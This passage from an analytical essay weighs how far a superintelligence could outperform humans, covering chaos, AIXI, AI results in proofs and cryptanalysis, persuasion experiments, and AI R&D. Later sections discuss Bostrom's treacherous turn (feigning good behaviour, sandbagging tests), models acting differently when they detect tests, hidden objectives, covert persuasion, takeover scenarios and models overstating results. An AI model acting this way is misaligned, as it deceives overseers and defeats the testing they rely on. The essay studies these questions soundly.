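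In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why AI weather models forecast as well as they do. The training records leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, so a model can learn their average effect on large weather systems without picking up the errors that grow out of them. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the forecast in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed error growth closer to that of a physical simulation, but was useful for only 2.0 days.

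An old estimate held that forecasting from past records would require about 10³⁰ years of data. It assumed a method that looks for past weather almost identical to today's. Neural networks don't need such a match, and current models learn from about 40 years of data. Showing that one method must fail can therefore make the limit on performance look much lower than it is. Even so, doubling the limit on weather forecasts would only take it from two weeks to a month, and none of this suggests that a superintelligence could predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

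### Steering and preparing without a forecast

Predicting a chaotic system is only one way to get what we want from it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players usually catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the table where they can't predict the ball. A machine with faster reactions and better aim might do this more reliably, so pinball could leave very little room above human performance in predicting bounces but much more in scoring points.

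Frequent corrections can also control a chaotic system. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another. Its motion can be unpredictable, but a rapid enough vibration will hold it upright. On Heninger's table, an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes at least half a millimetre after one bounce. A player who could correct the ball's path after every bounce would not need to predict the twelfth. AI Impacts observes that people already have some control over the weather through cloud seeding, though anyone trying to steer it would have to adjust their efforts daily.

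Preparation may be enough when an event can't be controlled. Palmer describes how forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the results vary. Relief agencies decide in advance how likely an extreme event, such as a flood, must be before they act, and send food, water and shelter once the forecast passes that level. They can do this without knowing whether the flood will come, and a superintelligence could prepare in the same way.

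These replies are good, but steering makes it harder for a machine to stay hidden. It has to keep observing and acting, which requires working sensors and effectors, and each correction gives people another chance to notice it or cut it off. Chaos also rules out some of the more fantastic takeover stories. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with factories making deadly nanomachines. No mind could work out such a chain in advance, but as AI Impacts recognises, few people's worries depend on stories like this.

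A machine could also be far ahead of us without being any better at long-range prediction. A million copies of an excellent engineer, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100 million years of work in one year. They might be no better than we are at forecasting next month's weather, but that would hardly reduce their advantage. Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks undoubtedly have ample room above human performance, so their argument limits what a superintelligence could do but doesn't show that it would be close to us in ability.

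How far a superintelligence could outperform people depends on how much of the world's predictable structure people have yet to discover. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that anyone who argues that little remains must also account for the progress people expect to make themselves. AI Impacts is also unconvinced by Barak and Edelman's claim that people with AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence on long-term goals. Rules of thumb for chaotic situations are hard to find and hard to use well, so intelligence still helps, even if each increase in it helps less.

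### DeepMind's threshold and the limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, say a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means doing better within a year than people could with 200,000 person-years of work.

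The definition limits its imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise people could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the problem. This limit is reasonable for a definition, but the people a system would actually face would have the AI tools of their own time. A system that passed the test could therefore have a much smaller lead over them than over the imaginary experts.

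Running many copies of a system might help it reach the threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every AI system developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people. The trend may not last that long, and Genewein and colleagues do not settle how well so many copies could work together.

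Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would still be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The table gives the limits they list, with an example of each.

| Limit | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Physics | A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to go halfway round the world |
| Real time | A ten-year drug trial takes ten years unless a simulation can replace it |
| Moving matter | A factory takes time, energy and materials to build |
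| Ignorance | Instruments have finite precision and can't observe everything |
| Complexity | Some problems would take any practical computer too many steps |
| Logic | No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

Most of these limits apply to people too, so they restrict a machine's absolute power more than its relative power. The real time an experiment takes is a partial exception, because people can catch up or intervene while the machine waits.

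The list also doesn't easily settle whether a superintelligence could stop ageing or simulate a human brain, as Genewein and colleagues admit. Results about complexity usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and a good approximate answer may be easy to find. Some of the supposed limits are also conjectures. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with their size. If a refutation is correct, at least one limit on performance is higher than many computer scientists believed.

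AIXI, a mathematical ideal developed by Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, gives an upper bound of a different kind. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and starts by treating worlds with shorter programs as more likely. It revises these probabilities as it makes observations, then chooses the actions that lead to the most reward on average. Hutter and Shane Legg, another co-author, measure an agent's intelligence by adding up its results in all these worlds:

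intelligence = sum over all computable worlds of 2^(−K) × V

where V is the reward the agent can expect in a world and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. A world whose program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. No agent can score higher than AIXI.

No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Real systems can only approximate it, and the most straightforward approximations need rapidly increasing computing power for each small gain. AIXI is also the best only on average, so a specialised program may beat it at a particular task.

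AIXI is therefore a ceiling on intelligence, but it doesn't show how far below that ceiling humans are. Go players have estimated how many handicap stones a perfect player could give a professional, but nobody has a similar figure for AIXI in our world. AIXI also wouldn't be omniscient, because it has to learn about the world from observation. If it knew the position of Heninger's ball only to within an atom's width, it couldn't predict where the ball would be after many more than 12 bounces.

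### Mathematics and cryptography

Results from AI systems can set a lower limit on how much room a task leaves above human performance. If a system does better than anyone had before, there must have been at least that much room for improvement. If it does worse than people, we learn little about how much room there is, because people or a later system might still improve.

Some of the clearest results come from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI had found a solution that does. The proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force, and it passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

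The agents took about 88 hours, and checking took another 17, according to figures from OpenAI that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

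That is a small fraction of the 200,000 years of work in the example above. The problem therefore left room to improve on what mathematicians had achieved in 26 years. But tens of thousands of coordinated experts never spent ten years on it, so the result doesn't show that the agents would have beaten such a group. The agents also benefited from computers being able to check a finished proof, which allows a system to try many approaches and discard the ones that fail.

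How much the agents contributed is also unclear. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the proof is evidence of what people and AI can do together. It still wouldn't be evidence that mathematicians were near a ceiling, because there was a proof left to find, whoever found it.

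Before this problem was solved, Palmer had linked it to the limits of weather forecasting. The proof doesn't determine those limits, because a flow that mathematicians construct to break down doesn't have to resemble the atmosphere.

Cryptography is a closer match than proof to the kind of power in premise 2, because a proof has no opponent, while people who design a code try to anticipate every attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Experts had examined HAWK for two years, and Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's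 designers withdrew it the next day.

Each bit of key strength doubles the work of breaking a code, so halving the strength of a 128-bit code would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. So there was a great deal of room above what the reviewers had achieved. The result doesn't show how many other codes have such weaknesses, and a sound code might have none for any mind to find. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so finding this attack helped the defenders. The same ability could help an attacker who found a weakness in a system already in use and kept it secret.

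### Persuasion

A machine with few resources of its own might depend on persuading people to help it. Heninger and Johnson think chaos could make persuasion harder. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts says errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow substantially in less than a second. Even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would therefore soon behave differently from the original in some respects. A superintelligence couldn't rely on testing thousands of sentences on the copy and then using the most effective one on the real person.

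This limits exact control, but persuasion doesn't usually need exact prediction. An advertiser doesn't know what any one customer will do but can still sell more by learning what works on most people. AI Impacts proposed looking at the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another, but hadn't done so. Experiments with AI provide a more direct test.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade for a living or in competitions. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are better evidence of persuasion than a change in what people say they believe. There was clearly room above skilled human performance. But giving to a charity is very different from handing over a password or ignoring a safety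 rule, and people might resist more strongly if they had something important to lose.

A machine with hostile goals might also have to hide what it was doing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

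The experiment didn't compare the chatbot with human persuaders, so it doesn't directly measure how much room there is above human performance. It suggests that an AI system can lose most of its persuasive power when it has to hide that it is trying to persuade. That should reassure anyone worried about slow manipulation through everyday conversations, but how much depends partly on how often the subject came up, since a handful of brief arguments over eight weeks would be a weak test. A shift of one point could also decide a close vote if a popular chatbot had the same effect on everyone. And a machine could argue openly for something that sounded reasonable while hiding only why it wanted it.

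### Inventing ways to train AI

The result is quite different for a task that could improve AI itself. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a new training method and compared the results with a recent human method they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent new methods.

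The two models that hadn't seen the method were clearly below good human researchers on this task. But the comparison was demanding, because most ideas that researchers try don't work, and Epoch AI compared the models with one that did. A fairer test of everyday research would give human teams the same problem and budget and count their failures too. Researchers would also need to test more than one problem to know how general the difference is.

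AI training may still have a lot of room for improvement, despite the models' poor results. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test fell by about a factor of three each year. Ten years of such progress would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000, so the methods used at the start were far from the best possible. They don't know when the gains will run out. If an AI system learned to find such improvements faster than people do, developers could use the improvements to train better systems for many other tasks, including those where AI is still behind people.

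## Reasoning about a mind whose plans we cannot foresee

Someone could accept everything above about handicaps, resources and headroom and still think it irrelevant, because a superintelligence far more capable than us might win in a way nobody has thought of. In that case, our failure to see how it would win shouldn't reassure us, and neither should our objections or our safety tests. This is partly right, since people can often tell that they will lose without knowing how. But it is easy to extend the argument so far that no evidence could count against it.

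### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky explains the sound part of this reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If he had to guess, he would pick whichever move looked best to him, and he would do the same for an ordinary grandmaster. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, so he can still make the testable prediction that Kasparov will usually win when the two play.

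Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes our inability to predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with enhanced intelligence. An editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't foresee all its moves, but they knew that it would try to win.

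The Arbital entry shows that this is different from plain ignorance. Imagine a second program that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities we would give to Deep Blue's moves. We would make the same forecast of either program's next move but different forecasts of who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move we thought unlikely, we suspect it has seen something we missed, and we expect to do worse. If the random program makes the same move, we expect to beat it sooner.

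### Whether the prediction carries over to a new contest

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns. He points out that this prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

If we don't know where the friend wants to go, we can predict only that the friend will get there. Similarly, we can't predict our own fate from "it will get what it wants" until we know something about what the machine wants. Arbital has a partial answer. If we found an alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that it was moving energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. This inference relies on instrumental convergence, so it has the limits described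 earlier.

We have nearly everything we need to predict that a chess grandmaster will win. The rules fix the goal, we can consult thousands of past games, and nothing outside the board matters. A struggle for control of the world has no agreed rules, and no machine has ever fought one. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a strong chess program can constantly surprise a novice with its moves, but the novice knows that the program won't knock over the board. So superiority in one domain may be no evidence of superiority in another.

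Even a small change to a familiar game can make a program's past results misleading. Stockfish's results in ordinary games weren't enough to predict who would win when it played without its queen against an amateur, and no one could have told from KataGo's results against people that amateurs could learn to beat it.

A superintelligence, in the strict sense of the word, would be better than us at strategy. That doesn't mean it would have an army, a hiding place or time to prepare, and the odds games suggest that these could decide the outcome.

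The prediction would have a better basis if AI systems had repeatedly beaten well-prepared teams of people at open-ended contests that were new to the systems. We could then reasonably expect them to win the next one. The record in 2026 is mixed, since AI has found a way, missed by experts, to attack a code, but has lost money running businesses.

"It would think of something" is therefore a reasonable reply to a critic who demands the exact plan, but it doesn't replace evidence that a winning plan exists. The reply is most convincing when the contest is complicated and the machine has many options. Arbital accepts that the reply can fail in very simple, closed games, where we may already know the best play.

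### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

The treatment of good behaviour raises a harder problem. Danaher argues that Bostrom defends the claim that superintelligence is dangerous much as some philosophers defend the existence of God.

Those philosophers are answering the evidential problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it were logically necessary for some greater good, but much suffering seems to serve no such purpose. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. On this argument, suffering that seems pointless probably is pointless, so God probably doesn't exist.

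Sceptical theists believe in God and deny that suffering which seems pointless probably is pointless. They say that we know only some of the goods and evils there are, and have no reason to think that these are representative of the rest. On their view, God may have a reason for a deer's suffering that we cannot grasp.

Optimists about AI propose keeping a new machine in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replies that a hostile machine would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. He calls the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". Before then, it might fail difficult tests on purpose, or even let its programmers destroy it if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

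| | Sceptical theism | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief under attack | A perfectly good God exists | A superintelligence could be an existential threat |
| Evidence against it | Some suffering seems pointless | The machine behaves well in tests |
| Reply | God may have reasons we can't grasp | The machine may be playing a longer game |
| Possible cost | We can't trust our moral judgments | We can't trust any AI system |

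Danaher is most interested in the costs in the last row. Critics of sceptical theism say that a sceptical theist who finds a badly hurt child tied to a tree has no good reason to help, because for all anyone knows, the child's suffering serves some greater good. Some add that God might have hidden reasons for lying to us in scripture. Sceptical theists deny that their view has these consequences, and Danaher doesn't try to settle the matter.

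Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar difficulty, and that people might respond in two opposite ways. One is to call the idea absurd. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and everybody sensibly ignores this in daily life. If a machine's past safety never counts as evidence of its future safety, a hostile superintelligence might already exist and be pretending to be stupid. In 2015, Danaher's examples of machines that might be doing this were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. On this view, we should drop or revise Bostrom's idea and go back to careful testing.

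The other response is to accept the idea and become much more worried than Bostrom. We would then have to shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system had already deceived us. The benefits of AI would not justify continuing, because a machine could be useful for years as part of a plan that eventually harmed us. Danaher doesn't say which response is right.

He does think suspicion of a machine is more reasonable than suspicion of God. If God created everything, everything we see is some evidence of his intentions, but we would see a machine only in settings its developers had contrived.

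### Whether the plans are really beyond us

The comparison with God's unknown reasons is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require the machine to have reasons we can't understand. We understand why a prisoner might behave well before a parole hearing. Danaher illustrates the treacherous turn with an academic who pretends not to care about a colleague's research in order to steal it. A machine would need a motive to deceive us, the ability to do it, and an opportunity. Researchers can investigate all three, which they can't do with God's reasons.

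Pessimists undermine their own argument if they go further and say that a superintelligence's reasoning is entirely beyond us. Danaher mentions an argument by Rob Lovering that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, because they all depend on some claim about what God would do. The case for AI risk has the same weakness, because it depends on premise 4, that a very powerful mind would seek the things we need. Pessimists cannot consistently dismiss a good test result on the grounds that such minds are mysterious and then claim to know that those minds would take our land and energy. They therefore have to rely on the modest kind of prediction in Yudkowsky's chess example and accept that evidence about the machine's goals is relevant.

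### How much a good test record is worth

Good behaviour can be evidence that a machine is safe without proving it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a hostile machine would be to fail the tests. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a machine is hostile, and that a harmless machine would pass every test. If a hostile machine would also pass every test, a perfect record leaves the chance at 10%. But if a hostile machine has a 20% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, passing all ten reduces that 10% to about 1.2%.

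The possibility of a treacherous turn removes the comfort we would take from a machine passing the tests. But even in the worst case, passing doesn't make the machine look more dangerous than before, so Danaher's more alarming response needs some other reason to think that hostile machines are likely.

Bostrom's supporters also can't consistently ignore good behaviour in a test if bad behaviour would worry them. The estimate of the danger before the test should equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. So if failing would raise the estimate, passing has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

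The calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Ten tests that a machine can recognise in the same way provide little more evidence than one. The size of the update therefore depends on whether the machine can tell when people are testing it, which developers can study directly.

People can also examine how a system works. Kaj Sotala objected to Danaher that people know enough about how existing systems work to be confident that none has made a treacherous turn. In a summary of his paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher concedes that he pushed the idea too far, but he still doubts that anyone would recognise the moment when a more advanced system first decided to deceive people.

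Later research gives some support to both of them. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Nobody can examine God in this way, but the model was not a superintelligence, and the teams knew there was something to find.

Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, also in 2025, found that models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and misbehave less when they do. This makes Bostrom's worry look much less absurd than it did when the examples were Watson and a self-driving car. The experiments also show that people can catch at least some systems doing this. The most hopeful possibility is that AI systems will be bad at deception before they are good at it, so developers will get warnings. Bostrom allows for only a brief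 interval between when a machine realises that it should deceive people and when it starts hiding that realisation. The interval's length probably depends on how fast the machine's abilities grow.

### What to count as possible

Danaher ends by asking for standards for claims about what a superintelligence could do. He worries that "outlandish and merely possible scenarios" carry great weight in the debate simply because people assume the machine would be so capable.

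Part of the trouble is that "possible" can mean several things. A scenario might contain no contradiction but break the laws of physics, be consistent with physics but need equipment the machine doesn't have, or be feasible but very unlikely. Starting a takeover by subtly altering someone's tone of voice fails because of the limits on prediction described earlier, but an AI might break into a badly protected computer under ordinary conditions. People who use a scenario to dismiss evidence should at least say what abilities and resources it needs and roughly how likely they think it is.

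The usual reply is that we shouldn't ignore unlikely disasters. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers estimated it was closer to 1 in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the whole species.

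This is a good rule for deciding which unlikely dangers to investigate and guard against, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely they are. A well-known objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anybody could stop us doing anything by describing a sufficiently terrible result. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair for AI disasters in general, since Carlsmith's estimate is above 10%, but it doesn't defend every particular story, such as one in which a quiz program is secretly a superintelligence.

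### The hold of the god scenario

The attention people give a scenario doesn't always match how likely they think it is. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes being preoccupied with a future in which a superintelligent machine suddenly arrives within a few decades and has complete power over humanity, leading to salvation, extinction or something worse. If asked, he would have put the chance of this well below 50%. Yet he hardly thought about the alternatives, such as slow progress, people keeping direct control, or human-level AI taking hundreds of years.

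He gives several reasons why the idea appealed to him. He liked science fiction, and he first met the idea in a very well-written blog post. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried too. His job had got him used to thinking about unlikely but serious threats. He also valued intelligence so highly that his self-esteem depended on it, and the thought of a being with far more of it terrified and thrilled him. Even a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection reminded him how helpless people might one day be.

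It was his new research on AI safety as a global public good, not arguments against the scenario, that freed him. The research made him think about other futures in detail, and he came to feel that he could contribute more in them. He admits that this made him *want* them to be more likely. Conversations with Grace and other researchers also helped, as did a magazine report on AI, although he disagreed with most of its arguments against worrying about extinction.

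Suppose the god scenario has a 20% chance and eight less dramatic futures have a 10% chance each. The god scenario is twice as likely as any of the others, but someone who plans only for it has an 80% chance of being unprepared. Ignoring the other futures is therefore a mistake, though the god scenario may still deserve more than a fifth of our attention if it is also the worst outcome.

Wulfsohn is one person, and he says he has no grounds to conclude that the scenario has led effective altruists to make bad decisions. But others have noticed how easily such stories come to mind. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the thought experiments in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

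The comparisons with gods and beetles probably have the same effect, because they leave out the resources, rivals and dates that would distinguish one future from another. This is a reason to check whether we have overestimated the god scenario, but it is not evidence that the scenario is false, and Wulfsohn still considers it a real possibility.

### The charge of faith

A less friendly explanation is that belief in superintelligence is a kind of religion. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) remarks that religious language is common in the debate. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the expectation of transcendent machines to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* mentions Way of the Future,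 which tried to organise a community of believers around an artificial god.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) offers plenty of material for this charge. It describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended a pattern in the progress of computer chips to the whole history of the universe and called the result our destiny. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The paper also mentions the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Some people expected something like this long before there was any evidence from computers.

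Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argue in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that people who believe the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, will come within about a century are fideists, meaning that they believe without evidence or even against it. Before believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen, a rationalist requires a proof or a deductive argument, and an empiricist must perceive the thing directly. Bringsjord and Bringsjord find neither proof nor observation behind belief in the Singularity. They conclude that such belief may be acceptable in religion but not in science.

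These categories leave too little room for ordinary forecasting. People buy insurance and predict elections without proof or the ability to see the future, and nobody accuses them of blind faith. The paper's evidence is also out of date. It argued against the Singularity on the grounds that a sharp toddler could "make a mockery" of any machine at conversation, but language models now converse far better than toddlers do. If the toddler's superiority was evidence against the Singularity in 2011, the loss of that superiority should be some evidence for it.

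*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a more serious version of the complaint. It says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. Whatever the merits of the book, this is the right kind of objection, because it concerns the argument and not its proponents' temperament. Yudkowsky's chess essay sets a suitable standard for answering it, since his belief about Kasparov could turn out false. People who expect disaster should likewise be able to say what would make them less worried, such as capable systems staying honest for years when lying would have benefited them and they had no sign that anybody was checking.

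If somebody would believe in superintelligence whatever the evidence, their confidence isn't evidence either way, so we should ignore it. But the claim could still be true, just as a comet could arrive even if a sect expected it for purely religious reasons.

### The charge of interest

Critics also suspect that talk of superintelligence is good for business. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 article in *Noema*, calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". It says that AI executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps them raise money and avoid democratic control, while people pay less attention to harms that AI already does, such as the constant surveillance of warehouse workers. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone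 to speed up the industry.

Some of this is a causal claim that researchers can check. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid progress then made people worry.

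Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation did not consistently fall. In one experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment found no such drop. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but it doesn't show how the same stories affect ministers or investors, who have limited time and money to divide.

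People on every side of the debate can also be accused of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that some people warning about AI are executives hoping for rules that would keep out competitors. Andreessen himself makes money from AI companies. Barnett and his co-authors, who reject the case for doom, run an AI company. But the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

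Commercial interest also can't explain where the argument came from. O'Sullivan himself traces it to remarks by von Neumann in the 1950s and the work of I. J. Good in the 1960s, decades before companies sold chatbots. Commercial interest may explain why so many people have heard the argument, but they can still examine its premises without trusting any executive.

Price advises decision-makers to filter out attacks on people's motives unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. Motives affect credibility when a company is the only source for a claim about its own system. A company has reasons to want people to think its AI is both extraordinarily powerful and perfectly safe, so outsiders should be able to test both claims.
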